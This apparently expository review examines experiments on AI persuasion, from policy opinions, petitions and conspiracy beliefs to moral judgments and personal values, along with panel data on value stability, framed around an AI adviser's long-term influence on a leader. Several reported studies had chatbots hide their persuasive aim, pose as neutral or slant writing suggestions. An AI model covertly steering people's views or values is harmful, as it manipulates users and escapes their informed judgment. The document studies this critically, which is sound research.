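Hackenburg and colleagues' June 2026 experiments included 18,978 conversations. Participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals, talked by text with a person or an AI system without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. To help the human persuaders, the researchers had them compete for prizes of up to £1,000 and gave most groups time to prepare.

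| Human persuaders | Preparation | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | none | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 selected laypeople | came through a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions | about eight hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
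| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | eight more hours, studying the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last row compares the debaters with the AI systems in the debaters' own experiment, while the other rows use averages across three experiments. In the coaching sessions, debaters could practise against the AI, read its instructions, see which of their old conversations had worked, and ask what it would have said at any point. Afterwards, they wrote longer messages with about 50% more factual claims. They improved by one point, which could have been due to chance.

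Human persuaders also differed little from one another. The best of the 275, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, four below the AI's. This fits the view that persuasion leaves limited room for skill, but the AI systems still went well beyond the human range by writing more. Debaters took a minute and a half to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly.

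Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI reply about as slowly as a debater, in messages of about the same length. Its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, and its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across all the human and AI conditions in the first two experiments, the number of factual claims very closely predicted the size of the persuasive effect. Human persuaders said that in most conversations they had relied more on stories, listening or the other person's values than on facts, and those conversations were no more persuasive than the rest.

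Whether these systems count as superhuman persuaders thus depends on what "the same conditions" means. They beat the best humans tested when both had the same time to talk to the same people, but only tied when both wrote at the same speed and length. A leader who reads her AI adviser's replies on a screen would get them at full speed and length. Much of the advantage might disappear in spoken conversation, where nobody can absorb 294 words at once.

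The role of volume counts against the idea, in the theory of vigilance, that people compare claims with what they already know. Thirty-seven claims in 14 minutes is roughly one every 23 seconds, which leaves little time to do that. Participants were hardly any more likely to feel that their partner had made things up when more of its claims were false, and false claims were about as closely linked to persuasion as true ones. People responded to how well supported a case seemed, and they mostly couldn't tell whether it really was well supported.

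### Do prior views block persuasion?

If they did, people who started out opposed to a proposal should have been the hardest to move. Among those people, 48 per cent supported the proposal after talking with an AI system, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking with different groups of humans. The AI's lead was also larger among people who had agreed less at the start. It was 8.7 points a quarter of the way up the range of starting views and 3.7 points three-quarters of the way up, although people who already agree have less room to move.

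This rules out the simplest version of the sceptics' claim. People who hold an opposing view on a policy still listen, and a stranger who has prepared for half an afternoon can persuade some of them. The theory of vigilance is consistent with this, because a good argument can work without trust, but it did not predict that so many people would change sides.

However, there are three reasons not to read 48 per cent as a rate of conversion. The figure counts someone who moves from 45 to 55 on the scale the same as someone who moves from 5 to 95, because both cross from opposition to support. The debaters had also chosen the ten proposals by vote, as the ones they expected to argue most persuasively, so they are unlikely to have picked questions on which voters had already made up their minds. Finally, most of the AI's average effect had disappeared five to ten months later, so many of the people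 who switched sides must have moved at least part of the way back.

Opinions of candidates are harder to change than opinions on policies, because voters are loyal to parties. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, Hause Lin and colleagues (2025) had AI systems argue for one candidate in the months before national elections. In the United States, a system arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 0–100 scale, and one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, the effects on opposing voters were about 10 points. The American effects are several times as large as those of advertisements, but far smaller than the effects of the same kind of conversation on policy views.

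So party loyalty in a polarised country is much harder to shift than an opinion on housing. Core values may also be hard to shift, since people have held them longer and connected them to more of their lives, but this is an extrapolation. Party loyalty may be hard to shift partly because opponents attack it constantly and supporters have their answers ready, whereas few people have ever had to defend the importance of kindness against a competent critic.

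### From opinions to actions

Changing an opinion is less useful to a persuader if people don't act on it. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI systems ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, facial recognition and the welfare of pigs. To sign, people had to go to a separate page and enter their name and email address. Conversations lasted about seven minutes, and the researchers had told the systems not to reveal that they were trying to persuade.

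The conversation made people 12.8 points more likely to sign the petition than a control group that had discussed something neutral in the first experiment, and 19.7 points more likely in the second. People also gave slightly more money to the organisation behind the petition. These effects are large for such a short conversation, and at least comparable with those of face-to-face canvassing in other petition studies.

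Hackenburg and colleagues found little relation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing it. The correlation was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment. Across eight persuasion strategies in the second, it was 0.18, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few strategies. Giving facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures, at 16.2 points. Helping people plan exactly when and how they would act came in at 21.2 points, and a mixture of all the strategies did best, at 23.7.

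The strategies differed little in their effect on signing, so the experiment could have missed a modest link between a strategy's effect on opinions and its effect on signing. Still, an exploratory analysis suggests why opinion change did not predict signing. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while signing rose mostly among people who had. The conversation convinced some sceptics, who then did not sign, and prompted some people who were already sympathetic to sign.

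This matters for a ruler because prompting is easier to overlook than persuading. Suppose a head of government has always had some sympathy for tougher policing but never made it a priority. An adviser could help her plan a policing bill, remind her of her past speeches and ask how she will feel if she leaves office without passing it. This could change what she does without changing any of her beliefs or values, so a questionnaire about her values would show no difference.

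In the June 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether persuasion could increase donations. An AI system and 18 professional fundraisers each tried to get people to donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the fundraisers' firm had campaigned for seven years. Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by 21.3 per cent of the bonus and the fundraisers raised them by 6.6 per cent. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered participants a new £1 bonus, and neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

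### How long the effects last

The same study provides the best evidence on how long changes in opinion last. When the researchers surveyed 2,782 participants again, five to ten months after their conversations, the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI's remaining effect of 1.9 points was small but probably real. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that an effect lasting for months is hard to explain as politeness towards the researchers. In the 2025 study of 19 models, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect remained after one month. The two studies used different people, models and issues, but together they suggest that most of the loss comes early and that a small part of the effect can last much longer.

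In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI*, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. GPT-4 Turbo, a model from OpenAI, then argued against those reasons over three rounds. Belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, roughly a quarter of the believers ended up doubtful, and the effect was as large two months later. Many psychologists had expected evidence to have little effect, because they thought people hold conspiracy beliefs to meet emotional needs.

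The effect may have lasted because it concerned a factual claim. Someone who learns why their evidence does not support the theory has a reason to go on doubting it, whereas someone with a view on rail fares hears new arguments from both sides every week. It may also have lasted because the conversations answered each person's own reasons for believing the theory, which a general message cannot do. Neither explanation has been properly tested, and two months is a much shorter follow-up period than ten.

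Some participants were not persuaded. In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) read the published transcripts and found people who treated the chatbot as gullible because it trusted official sources, or who got angry at arguing with a machine. They worry that some of these people may have ended up more convinced of their original views, which an average would hide. These examples are a small piece of evidence that people still judge whether a chatbot is a trustworthy source, at least when they have a strong view and a theory about who programmed the chatbot.

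In 2026 Costello and colleagues reported that a language model could also persuade people to believe conspiracy theories they had been unsure about, with effects about as large as when it argued against them. This makes the earlier result less reassuring, since it had seemed to show that evidence wins people over.

Nobody knows how the effects of repeated conversations combine. If each conversation caused a lasting shift of 1.9 points and the shifts added up, ten conversations on one subject would move someone 19 points permanently. The shifts may not add up at all, because later conversations would repeat arguments the person had already heard and discounted. Or they may more than add up, if each small shift makes the next argument easier to accept. Hackenburg and colleagues list this as a question for future work, and any estimate of how ten years with an AI adviser would change someone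 depends mostly on the answer.

### Writing with a one-sided assistant

In all the experiments above, someone argued with the participant, but *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, 2023) used a writing assistant instead. In this experiment, 1,506 people wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant, set up to favour one side, that suggested how to continue their sentences. Their posts leaned towards that side, and so did their own opinions in a survey straight afterwards.

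Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested the same idea with 2,582 participants and more contentious subjects, including the death penalty and voting rights for people with criminal convictions. Opinions again moved towards the assistant's side. Most participants did not notice that the suggestions were slanted or think they had been influenced. Telling them about the bias, before or after the task, did not remove the effect.

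The shifts were modest, and the researchers measured them only within the session. But the experiments show a weakness that debate does not exploit, because people are vigilant about what others say and these participants were reading their own paragraph. A sentence someone has accepted and signed feels like their own view, and people generally like to agree with what they have said. Politicians sign many texts that others drafted, so speechwriters have always had this kind of influence. But a speechwriter's opinions are known, and a leader's staff can argue with the speechwriter about a draft.

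### What the trials can say about values

Some features of these experiments probably make persuasion look easier than it is. Participants were paid to read, about £12 an hour in the June 2026 study, whereas most people outside a study would stop reading. The researchers also excluded people who failed an engagement check. The questions were mostly about policies on which many people have weak or half-formed views, and in the main comparison no one argued for the other side.

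Other features of these experiments probably make persuasion look harder than it is. The persuaders were strangers who had only one attempt, and participants came to earn a fee rather than to get help. All the AI conversations were in text, and nobody has compared AI with human experts in speech, where humans might do better.

We would learn little about values from these trials even if they were run perfectly, because none of the trials of AI persuaders described here tested for the linked changes across several values that Schwartz's circle predicts. Deep canvassing came closest, by changing attitudes towards a whole group of people, and its effect was lasting but tiny.

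The way AI systems persuaded people also suggests that people's values mostly didn't change. If someone comes to support lower speed limits after reading a dozen claims about road deaths, the natural explanation is that her beliefs have changed, not how much she cares about safety. Giving people more facts also has a limit, since no statistics show how much loyalty matters compared with honesty. The doorstep experiments are more relevant to that kind of question, and in them arguments alone had no effect.

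Changes in attitudes could still change values over time. A leader who has been persuaded of one security measure after another, and has defended each in public, may come to think of herself as someone who puts security first, and then act accordingly on issues no one raised with her. Psychologists have long suspected that people learn what they care about partly by observing their own behavior. An experiment that measures one attitude before and after a 14-minute conversation would not detect this effect.

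## Experiments on values and moral judgments

Long before chatbots existed, psychologists often changed people's values in laboratory experiments, at least temporarily. *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* (Russo, Danioni and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 25 such experiments, all based on Schwartz's theory. The effect sizes reported as Cohen's d are mostly between 0.4 and 0.6, which Rahman and colleagues describe as small to medium.

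These effects seem surprisingly large compared with those of campaign advertisements, which barely changed opinions of candidates. One reason may be that the experimenters usually asked about values within minutes of the task, while it was still fresh in participants' minds. Only two of the 25 experiments measured values again a month or more later. Most participants were also university students, who may be better at guessing what result a psychologist hopes for.

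### Three ways to move a value

Priming means exposing people to something that brings a value to mind. In one experiment, people comfortable in both Western and Chinese culture looked at ten pictures from one of the two cultures. Those who saw Western pictures then gave more importance to personal success and independence (d = 0.40), and those who saw Chinese pictures gave more to tradition and other people's welfare (d = 0.43). In another experiment, watching scenes from the film *Into the Wild* led people to give more importance to concern for all people and nature (d = 0.40) and less to order and tradition (d = 0.53). Russo and colleagues warn that priming may only make a value easier to think of. Priming experiments in general have also often failed to replicate.

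Self-confrontation shows people a gap between their answers and something they would like to be true of themselves. Sometimes the gap is within the answers, as when an experimenter tells someone who ranked freedom first and equality last that she seems to want freedom mainly for herself. In other cases the gap is between the person and others. Maio and colleagues had participants rank values and compare their rankings with an invented average ranking by their peers. Participants then read a short essay on the value their peers supposedly prized and wrote down why their peers might prize it. That value became more important to them and the opposing values less important, as Schwartz's circular model of values predicts.

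The third technique is to have people give the reasons themselves. *Convincing Yourself to Care About Others* (Arieli, Grant and Sagiv, 2014) combined it with the other kinds of prompting in a 30-minute session meant to make students care more about helping people. Participants read evidence that helping others is good for the helper and more common than most people think. They ticked off helpful things they had done, wrote about one of them, and then wrote an essay to convince a panel that helping matters. The control group did similar exercises about whether personality can change.

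After the session, students in the United States and Israel rated benevolence as more important (d = 0.53) and were more willing to volunteer. In a further experiment, the increase remained four weeks later (d = 0.43). This is the best evidence in the review that a half-hour session can change a value beyond the same day.

It isn't strong evidence, though. The three experiments had 142 participants in total, and Russo and colleagues calculate that the four-week test had a power of 0.73, so a study of its size would miss a real effect that large about a quarter of the time. Small studies that do find an effect tend to overstate it. Participants may also have remembered writing that helping matters, and felt awkward about saying otherwise a month later. The session promoted a value that nearly everyone approves of. Fourteen of the 25 experiments tried only to make people care more about others,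 and it is presumably harder to persuade people who value loyalty to value it less.

Russo and colleagues rely partly on a model by Bardi and Goodwin, in which values can change through automatic reactions to cues or through deliberate thought. In this model, a single cue can start a change, but the change is more likely to last if the cues come gradually and repeatedly, as they would from a daily adviser. Almost all the experiments were single sessions, however, so they provide little evidence on whether the model is right on this point.

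### Values that nobody has had to defend

Party supporters constantly practice defending their loyalty, but Maio and Olson proposed that people hardly ever practice defending many of their values. They called these values truisms, meaning claims that hardly anyone questions. People learn values as children from others who share them, and since nobody around them argues that kindness is bad, they never need to work out why it is good.

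If that is right, people's values are in some ways less well defended than their opinions, contrary to the common view. Blankenship and colleagues reasoned this way when they tried to change people's attitudes by attacking the values behind them. People have practised defending their opinion of affirmative action (policies that favour disadvantaged groups in hiring and admissions), but few have practised defending equality. Participants who read a message against equality then rated equality less favourably and felt less sure of their rating.

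Asking people for their reasons can be enough to change how important they consider a value. When Maio and Olson had people list why caring about others was or was not important to them, participants then rated it as more important, which suggests that their earlier ratings did not rest on settled reasons. People without worked-out reasons are easier to influence, and the influence can strengthen a value they already hold. Attacks on a value do not always make it less important to people. When Blankenship and colleagues asked people to recall a time when they had doubted the value of freedom, participants became less confident about it but did not rate it any lower.

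Inoculation, as psychologists call it, seems to be a simple defence against persuasion. Bernard and colleagues had participants write down reasons for or against equality before reading an essay that attacked it. Both groups then rated equality as more important than the control group did (d = 0.57). Even writing against equality may have helped because it exposed people to a weak version of the attack first.

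A head of government has had plenty of inoculation on values such as national security and personal freedom, which she has defended in hundreds of interviews. Interviewers haven't asked her why she should be patient with her children or loyal to a friend who has become an embarrassment. If the truism account is right, an adviser would meet the least resistance on values she hasn't had to defend, and she could protect them somewhat by writing down why they matter to her before anyone questions them.

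One weakness in the case for vulnerability is that some people never based their loyalties on arguments, so refuting arguments doesn't remove the basis for those loyalties. Russo and colleagues note that people see their values as close to their ideal selves and are generally satisfied with them. People also tend to remember events that fit their values vividly and to reinterpret events that don't. A laboratory attack lasts a few minutes, and then the participant goes home to people who share her values. None of these experiments tested an adviser who is there every day, which could have a different effect.

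### A conversation that took no side

The chatbots used by Rahman and colleagues did none of this deliberately, which makes the shift they caused more surprising. Every conversation opened with the same prewritten message, which asked what to consider before giving advice. Participants then typed freely for up to ten minutes. The dilemmas came from real Reddit posts. In one, a young man with a sports scholarship wants to be a personal trainer, but his stepfather wants him to study law. In another, a 23-year-old who looks after a sibling with a learning disability has signed a lease two hours away. Each dilemma had one defensible answer that favored personal aims and another that favored other people. The control group read about 350 words of text, compiled from the same three chatbots, that only restated what was already in the dilemma.

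Rahman and colleagues scored each person by subtracting the weight she gave to other people and social order from the weight she gave to her own success and independence. The effect of a chatbot was then

(chat group after − chat group before) − (control group after − control group before)

| Chatbot | Effect just after the conversation (scale points) | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.43 | 0.51 |
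| Claude | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Gemini | 0.31 | 0.37 |

These effects are about as large as those of deliberate attempts to change values. All the groups started out giving more weight to others than to personal aims, but the three chat groups ended up giving slightly more weight to personal aims. Self-enhancement rose by 0.54 to 0.59 points more in these groups than in the control group. Concern for others fell only in relative terms, because people rated success as more important while their uncorrected ratings of concern for others hardly changed.

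The value scores also shifted together, in the pattern that Schwartz's circle predicts for a real change in values. A single rotation of the circle accounted for at least 99 per cent of the average movement in each chat group. Evidently, a person's scores can shift in this pattern and then return while she works on the next dilemma, which took about six minutes. The pattern therefore suggests that the movement was more than noise, but it doesn't show that the change will last.

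By then the difference from the control group was between −0.06 and +0.08 points. The recovery was a little less complete on the circle, where the chat groups were still 0.22 to 0.24 points from where they had begun, down from 0.36 to 0.41 just after the conversation. But the control group had also drifted 0.17 points in a broadly similar direction. Writing advice on one dilemma after another, and answering questions about values each time, seems to shift people's answers a little even without a chatbot.

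It is unclear why the shift was towards personal success. Rahman and colleagues point to earlier findings that chatbots' answers reflect the priorities of Western, educated and rich populations, who give more weight to achievement and autonomy. This is plausible, since three companies' systems pushed people in almost the same direction. But the people who chatted also spent about four minutes longer on the dilemma, so extra thinking time could explain some of the effect. The chatbots might also have had more to say about salaries and careers than about a partner's feelings.

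When participants wrote their advice, they reused words and ideas from their own conversations with the chatbot. Their advice matched their own conversation more closely than it matched another person's conversation with the same chatbot about the same dilemma. However, the people whose priorities changed most were not those who borrowed most or those who thought most highly of the chatbot.

### A chatbot told to push

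In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) instead told the chatbot which way to push people's moral judgments. They recruited 53 young adults at the University of Hong Kong and showed each one eight short scenarios, such as a manager who promotes a relative despite her poor work, or a teacher who hits a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep. Participants rated how immoral each act was, from 1 to 9, and how much punishment it deserved. Then they talked with a chatbot for five minutes, speaking aloud and reading its replies, and rated the same act again.

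In four rounds, the chatbot discussed the act and tried to change the participant's rating. If the participant had rated the act above 5, it argued for leniency, and if below 5, for strictness. If the rating was exactly 5, it picked a side at random. The researchers had told it to present itself as neutral, use questions and comparisons, and never reveal which way it was pushing. In the other four rounds, a second chatbot chatted about a harmless topic, such as whether cats are better than dogs. About two weeks later, 47 participants rated all the acts again.

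| Rounds | Immorality rating before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot pushed for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot pushed for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Harmless conversation (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The same person could become stricter about one act and more lenient about another, depending on the chatbot's goal. Teng and colleagues say that the effect grew over the two weeks, but the difference between the last two ratings could easily be due to chance for both the stricter and the more lenient shifts.

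Views on punishment changed much less. They shifted modestly in the chatbot's direction just after the conversations, but two weeks later the overall effect was gone. By then, people the chatbot had pushed towards strictness did want more punishment, but those it had pushed towards leniency never changed their views. Teng and colleagues suggest that this is because they told the chatbot to change only judgments of immorality, and because deciding on a punishment is a separate step from judging an act. That may be so, but someone whose moral values had changed would probably also change her mind about what wrongdoers deserve.

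Participants rated the two chatbots as about equally likable and convincing, and Teng and colleagues conclude that they did not notice the persuasion. The ratings don't quite show this. People can find a chatbot likable and convincing while knowing that it is trying to persuade them, and the ratings did not cover whether participants thought the chatbot had tried to change their minds.

### Would the ratings have moved anyway?

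There is a bigger problem with the design. The chatbot always pushed people towards the other side of the midpoint, and extreme ratings tend to drift back towards the middle without any help. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. A rating reflects partly what a person thinks and partly her mood, the wording, or how she happened to picture the scene. Someone who gives an 8 is more likely than not to have been having a harsh moment, so her next rating will probably be a bit lower. The usual estimate is

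expected second rating = average + r × (first rating − average)

where r is the correlation between people's first and second ratings. Suppose that r is 0.7 over two weeks, and take 5.6 as the average, which is where the harmless rounds started. With no persuasion at all, a first rating of 7.48 would become about 6.9, and one of 3.19 would become about 3.9. The actual ratings after two weeks were 6.81 and 4.67. On these figures, regression could account for nearly all the lasting shift towards leniency and about half of the shift towards strictness. The 0.7 is an assumption, and a higher correlation would leave more for the chatbot to explain.

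The harmless rounds are a poor check on regression to the mean, because their ratings began near the middle, where regression would barely move them. Teng and colleagues' overall index of persuasion doesn't solve the problem either. In the persuasion rounds, it counted any movement towards the chatbot's side as positive, so drift from both ends added up. In the harmless rounds, it counted rises as positive and falls as negative, so drift from the two ends cancelled out. Although this scoring favoured finding a difference between the two kinds of round, the difference after two weeks was only just significant (p = 0.043).

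Teng and colleagues address this objection in their supplement. They split the harmless rounds into those with first ratings above 5 and those below 5, and compared each set with the persuasion rounds that had started on the same side. During the five-minute conversation, ratings changed in the persuasion rounds but not in the matching harmless ones. This answers the objection well for the immediate effect. The stable ratings in the harmless rounds are also what one would expect if people could still remember their first rating.

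Teng and colleagues' answer for the two-week effect is much weaker. Between the second and third ratings, high ratings from the harmless rounds fell significantly, which they attribute to regression to the mean, while ratings the chatbot had already lowered stayed the same. They take this as a sign that the persuasion lasted, but the gap between the two groups also shrank. If the harmless rounds were catching up, the chatbot may partly have sped up a drop that would have happened anyway. They don't report the comparison that would settle this, which is the change from the first rating to the last in persuaded people and in equally extreme people who had only chatted about cats.

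The chatbot changed ratings on the day, and some of the shift towards strictness probably lasted for two weeks. It is unclear whether the shift towards leniency lasted. The researchers could have avoided most of these problems by choosing the chatbot's direction by coin toss for every scenario. Regression to the mean would then have affected both directions equally, and any remaining difference would have come from the chatbot.

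### Is a rating of one act a value?

Even if all the changes lasted, they would be closer to changes in attitude than to the changes in moral values described in the study's title, because participants were rating particular acts. A rating can also change because the person imagines different facts. The researchers told the chatbot that, when arguing for leniency, it should bring up pressure on the wrongdoer, missing information and whether the harm could be undone. A participant who comes to think that the manager may have known something about his relative that others didn't will rate the promotion as less immoral, even if she disapproves of favouritism as much as before.

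The scenarios would have allowed a better test of whether values changed. Three of the eight are about favouritism: the manager and his relative, a judge who takes a criminal case in which a friend is the defendant, and a player who passes only to his friends. A participant whose concern for fairness had weakened should have become more lenient about all three, including any she had not discussed. The chatbot chose its direction separately for each act, so it could have pushed the same person towards leniency on the manager and strictness on the judge. If she followed it both times, her ratings changed but her concern for fairness neither weakened nor strengthened.

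### Good reasons, no reasons and absurd ones

Moral advice from AI can also change people's answers without their weighing it much. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, gave British participants everyday dilemmas. In one, someone has promised to sell a laptop to an uncle for 200 dollars, then finds it would fetch 300 online. Participants marked on a 100-point scale whether the person should act generously or selfishly.

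In the first of three studies, participants read four sentences of advice for one side or the other, written by an OpenAI model. Some believed the advice came from the AI, others from a philosopher with a doctorate. People who read the selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish. Participants trusted the philosopher more, but advice they believed came from the AI changed their answers just as much.

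The second study varied the track record of a chatbot called AdviceAI. Participants first asked it for help with problems of their choice. Half of them got useful answers, and the other half got nonsense, such as a suggestion to deal with lazy teammates through daily interpretive dance. Those who got nonsense rated the advice about 70 points lower on a 100-point scale. But when AdviceAI then gave sensible-sounding advice on the laptop or a similar dilemma, they followed it as much as the other participants did.

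In the third study, AdviceAI always recommended the selfish option, and the researchers varied its justification. One group read sensible reasons. Another read the bare recommendation followed by a neutral summary of the dilemma, to keep the length the same. The last group read that laptops can become sentient and would feel unappreciated at the lower price. The bare recommendation moved people about 7 points toward the selfish option, and the sensible reasons persuaded them no more than that. The absurd reasons moved people about 7 points away from it, though Landes and colleagues had not predicted this result and advise caution about it.

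They conclude that people follow moral advice if it "seems good enough". Readers check for obvious nonsense and, if they find none, give some weight to the recommendation itself. This fits only half of the theory of vigilance. Participants checked the message, since they rejected the absurd one. They judged the source correctly but hardly used that judgment.

The result seems to conflict with the experiments on policy opinions, where AI persuaded people by giving them many facts. But an argument about speed limits can contain a dozen facts that the listener did not know, whereas everyone who reads about the laptop already knows that 300 dollars is more than 200 and that breaking a promise may hurt an uncle, so the reasons told them little that was new. Some participants may also have already wanted to sell to the stranger and welcomed the permission. Someone who follows the recommendation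 about the laptop has not necessarily changed how she weighs money against promises. Landes and colleagues did not follow participants up, and they suspect that the effect is short-lived because people responded to the recommendation without thinking much about the issue.

### Why one shift faded and the other lasted

Across these studies, a few minutes with an AI system changed people's answers about right and wrong, or about what matters to them, and their opinion of the AI hardly predicted how much their answers changed. A leader who thinks her AI adviser is somewhat foolish might therefore still be influenced by it.

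The studies by Rahman and colleagues and by Teng and colleagues differ on how long such changes last. Apart from regression to the mean, the most likely explanation is that they asked people different things the second time. Teng and colleagues showed participants the same eight sentences again. Someone who had decided that the teacher with the ruler was worse than they first thought could remember that conclusion, much as people who learned what was wrong with the evidence for a conspiracy theory still doubted it two months later. Rahman and colleagues gave people a new dilemma and a new set of portraits, so nothing reminded them of the earlier conversation. That conversation had changed which values were at the front of their minds, and the new dilemma, about a different family, brought other values to mind.

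It could also matter that one chatbot was trying to change something and the other wasn't. The session by Arieli and colleagues also had a clear aim, and its effect on a value lasted at least four weeks. If so, a chatbot that tried to change a person's values and had her write the arguments herself might do better than either study suggests. None of the three AI studies tried this.

Researchers could separate these explanations by combining methods that the studies have already used. They could randomly choose which way the chatbot pushes, and measure values with Schwartz's questionnaire before the conversation, just after it and a month later. They could also ask about acts that the chatbot never mentioned. If a participant still excused the manager after a month but judged every other kind of favouritism as before, the chatbot would have changed only her judgment of that manager.

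## Surveys that follow the same adults for years

The experiments on values followed people for weeks, but the question about the head of government concerns ten years. Panel surveys cover periods that long by asking the same people the same questions every year or two, sometimes for decades. They show how much people's values change when nobody in particular is trying to change them, and an adviser's influence would have to appear as change beyond that. Because participants receive no treatment, the surveys can't show what a persuader would do.

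### How well adults keep their place

Milfont, Milojev and Sibley (2016), in *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood*, tracked 3,962 New Zealanders aged 25 to 75 over three years and found that their value priorities were highly stable. The one exception was women's conservation values (security, conformity and tradition), whose stability peaked at about age 50 and then declined.

Older New Zealanders gave more weight than younger ones to tradition and other people's welfare, and less to status and independence. Milfont and colleagues take this as a sign that values shift slowly as people mature. But the older generation may have cared more about tradition all their lives, and three years of surveys is too short to rule that out.

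Vecchione and colleagues surveyed the same young adults for eight years. On average, conservation, concern for others and power became more important to them, and achievement became less important. This fits Schwartz's theory imperfectly, because power and achievement are neighbours on his circle of values and would normally move together. Individuals' changes fitted the theory better, as they did in the four panel studies that Bardi, Lee and colleagues (2009) report in *The structure of intraindividual value change*.

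Vecchione and colleagues also compared each person's rankings of the ten values at different dates. For three-quarters of the participants, the correlation between the first ranking and the one four years later was above 0.45. It was lower for the rest, so a fair number of people in their twenties either reordered their priorities quite a lot or answered carelessly.

Values become more stable through adolescence and early adulthood. In *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence*, correlations between the same adolescents' values three years apart ranged from 0.30, for freedom to choose one's own actions, to 0.56, for obeying rules. A master's thesis by Jin (2010), *Stability and change in values*, pooled longitudinal studies from across the life span and found that stability rises to a peak in the later part of emerging adulthood, roughly the late twenties.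 Values were about as stable as occupational interests and more stable than personality traits. Almost everyone who comes to hold great power is well past their late twenties.

### Noise looks like change

All these correlations understate how stable values are. A respondent who hurries or misreads a question gives an answer that is slightly off, and next time she will be off in some other way. The correlation between two dates then falls below 1 even if nobody has changed. The usual correction is

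true correlation = observed correlation ÷ reliability

where reliability is the correlation we would see if nobody had changed at all. The retests of Israeli and German students suggest something around 0.75 or 0.8 for a single value. If reliability is 0.8, the averages that Vecchione and colleagues found over four years, 0.69 and then 0.77, become 0.86 and 0.96. If it is 0.75, they become 0.92 and 1.03, and a correlation can't exceed 1. So the corrected figures are rough, but much of the apparent change in these young adults was probably noise.

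The same comparison works over longer periods. In the 1930s the psychologist E. Lowell Kelly gave engaged couples a questionnaire about their values, and surveyed them again twenty years later. Replication Index's *Personality over time* (2021) compares his results with retests after a single year, which contain measurement noise but little real change. It concludes that values were not perfectly stable over the twenty years.

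Even after correcting for noise, researchers need at least three surveys to tell whether a change lasted. Someone who answers 3 in one year and 5 two years later may have changed her mind for good, or she may be about to go back to 3.

### Two models of a changed answer

Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, describe two models of how people's answers change between surveys. In the settled dispositions model, adults have fixed baselines, so current events can shift their answers, but the answers later return to those baselines. In the active updating model, experience changes people's answers, and they stay changed until something else changes them.

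The models disagree about which earlier answers help to predict the next one. If people update, the latest answer already contains everything they have learned, and older answers add nothing. If they have baselines, every past answer is an equally good clue to the baseline, and the best prediction is the average. Kiley and Vaisey put both possibilities into one equation:

expected third answer = α + β × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer]

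They want to know the weight φ (phi), which should be 0.5 if everyone has a settled baseline and approach 1 if people update. The number β measures consistency and would be 0 if people answered at random. The constant α absorbs any shift that the whole population shares.

Suppose a panel survey asks a woman, on a seven-point scale, whether her government should do more to reduce income differences. She answers 3 and, two years later, 5. Ignoring α and β, the settled model predicts a third answer of about 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 3 = 4, and the updating model predicts about 5. If φ is 0.6, the prediction is 4.2.

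Kiley and Vaisey estimated φ for 183 questions in the General Social Survey. They used answers from three groups of American adults, each interviewed three times over four years between 2006 and 2014. Most of the estimates fell between 0.5 and 0.6. For 75 questions, about 40 per cent, they found no sign of updating. These included many on abortion, civil liberties, race and gender.

Kiley and Vaisey work through one question in detail, on whether a woman pregnant as a result of rape should be able to have a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people who answered three times, 257 switched between the first and second interviews. If all the switches were temporary, about half of the switchers, 129, should have repeated their new answer at the third interview by chance, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey conclude that about 18 people, under 1 per cent of the sample, made a lasting change. Their estimate is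 a little low, because the expected 129 already includes half of any real converts. On the same assumptions the number is nearer 37, which is still under 2 per cent, on a question where φ was higher than for most others.

Lasting change did appear where one would expect it. Confidence in the leaders of the executive branch had a φ of 0.95 in the group interviewed from 2008 to 2012, when Barack Obama replaced George W. Bush and the question was then about different people. Answers to all six questions on gay rights also showed lasting change, in years when leading politicians were changing their positions. Changes in habits that involve other people, such as going to church, tended to last too. Kiley and Vaisey suggest that people who start attending make friends there, and those friends keep them coming.

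Younger and older people differed consistently on only 22 of the 108 questions with some updating, and younger people usually updated more. On whether most people can be trusted, the signs of updating disappeared after age 30. Older people updated more on eight questions, including whether ageing parents should live with their children, which young adults may not yet have had reason to think about.

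### What the equation can miss

Kiley and Vaisey point out that noise pushes φ towards 0.5. If answers are noisy, a woman's second answer of 5 may be partly accidental, so her first answer still contains information even if her view really has changed.

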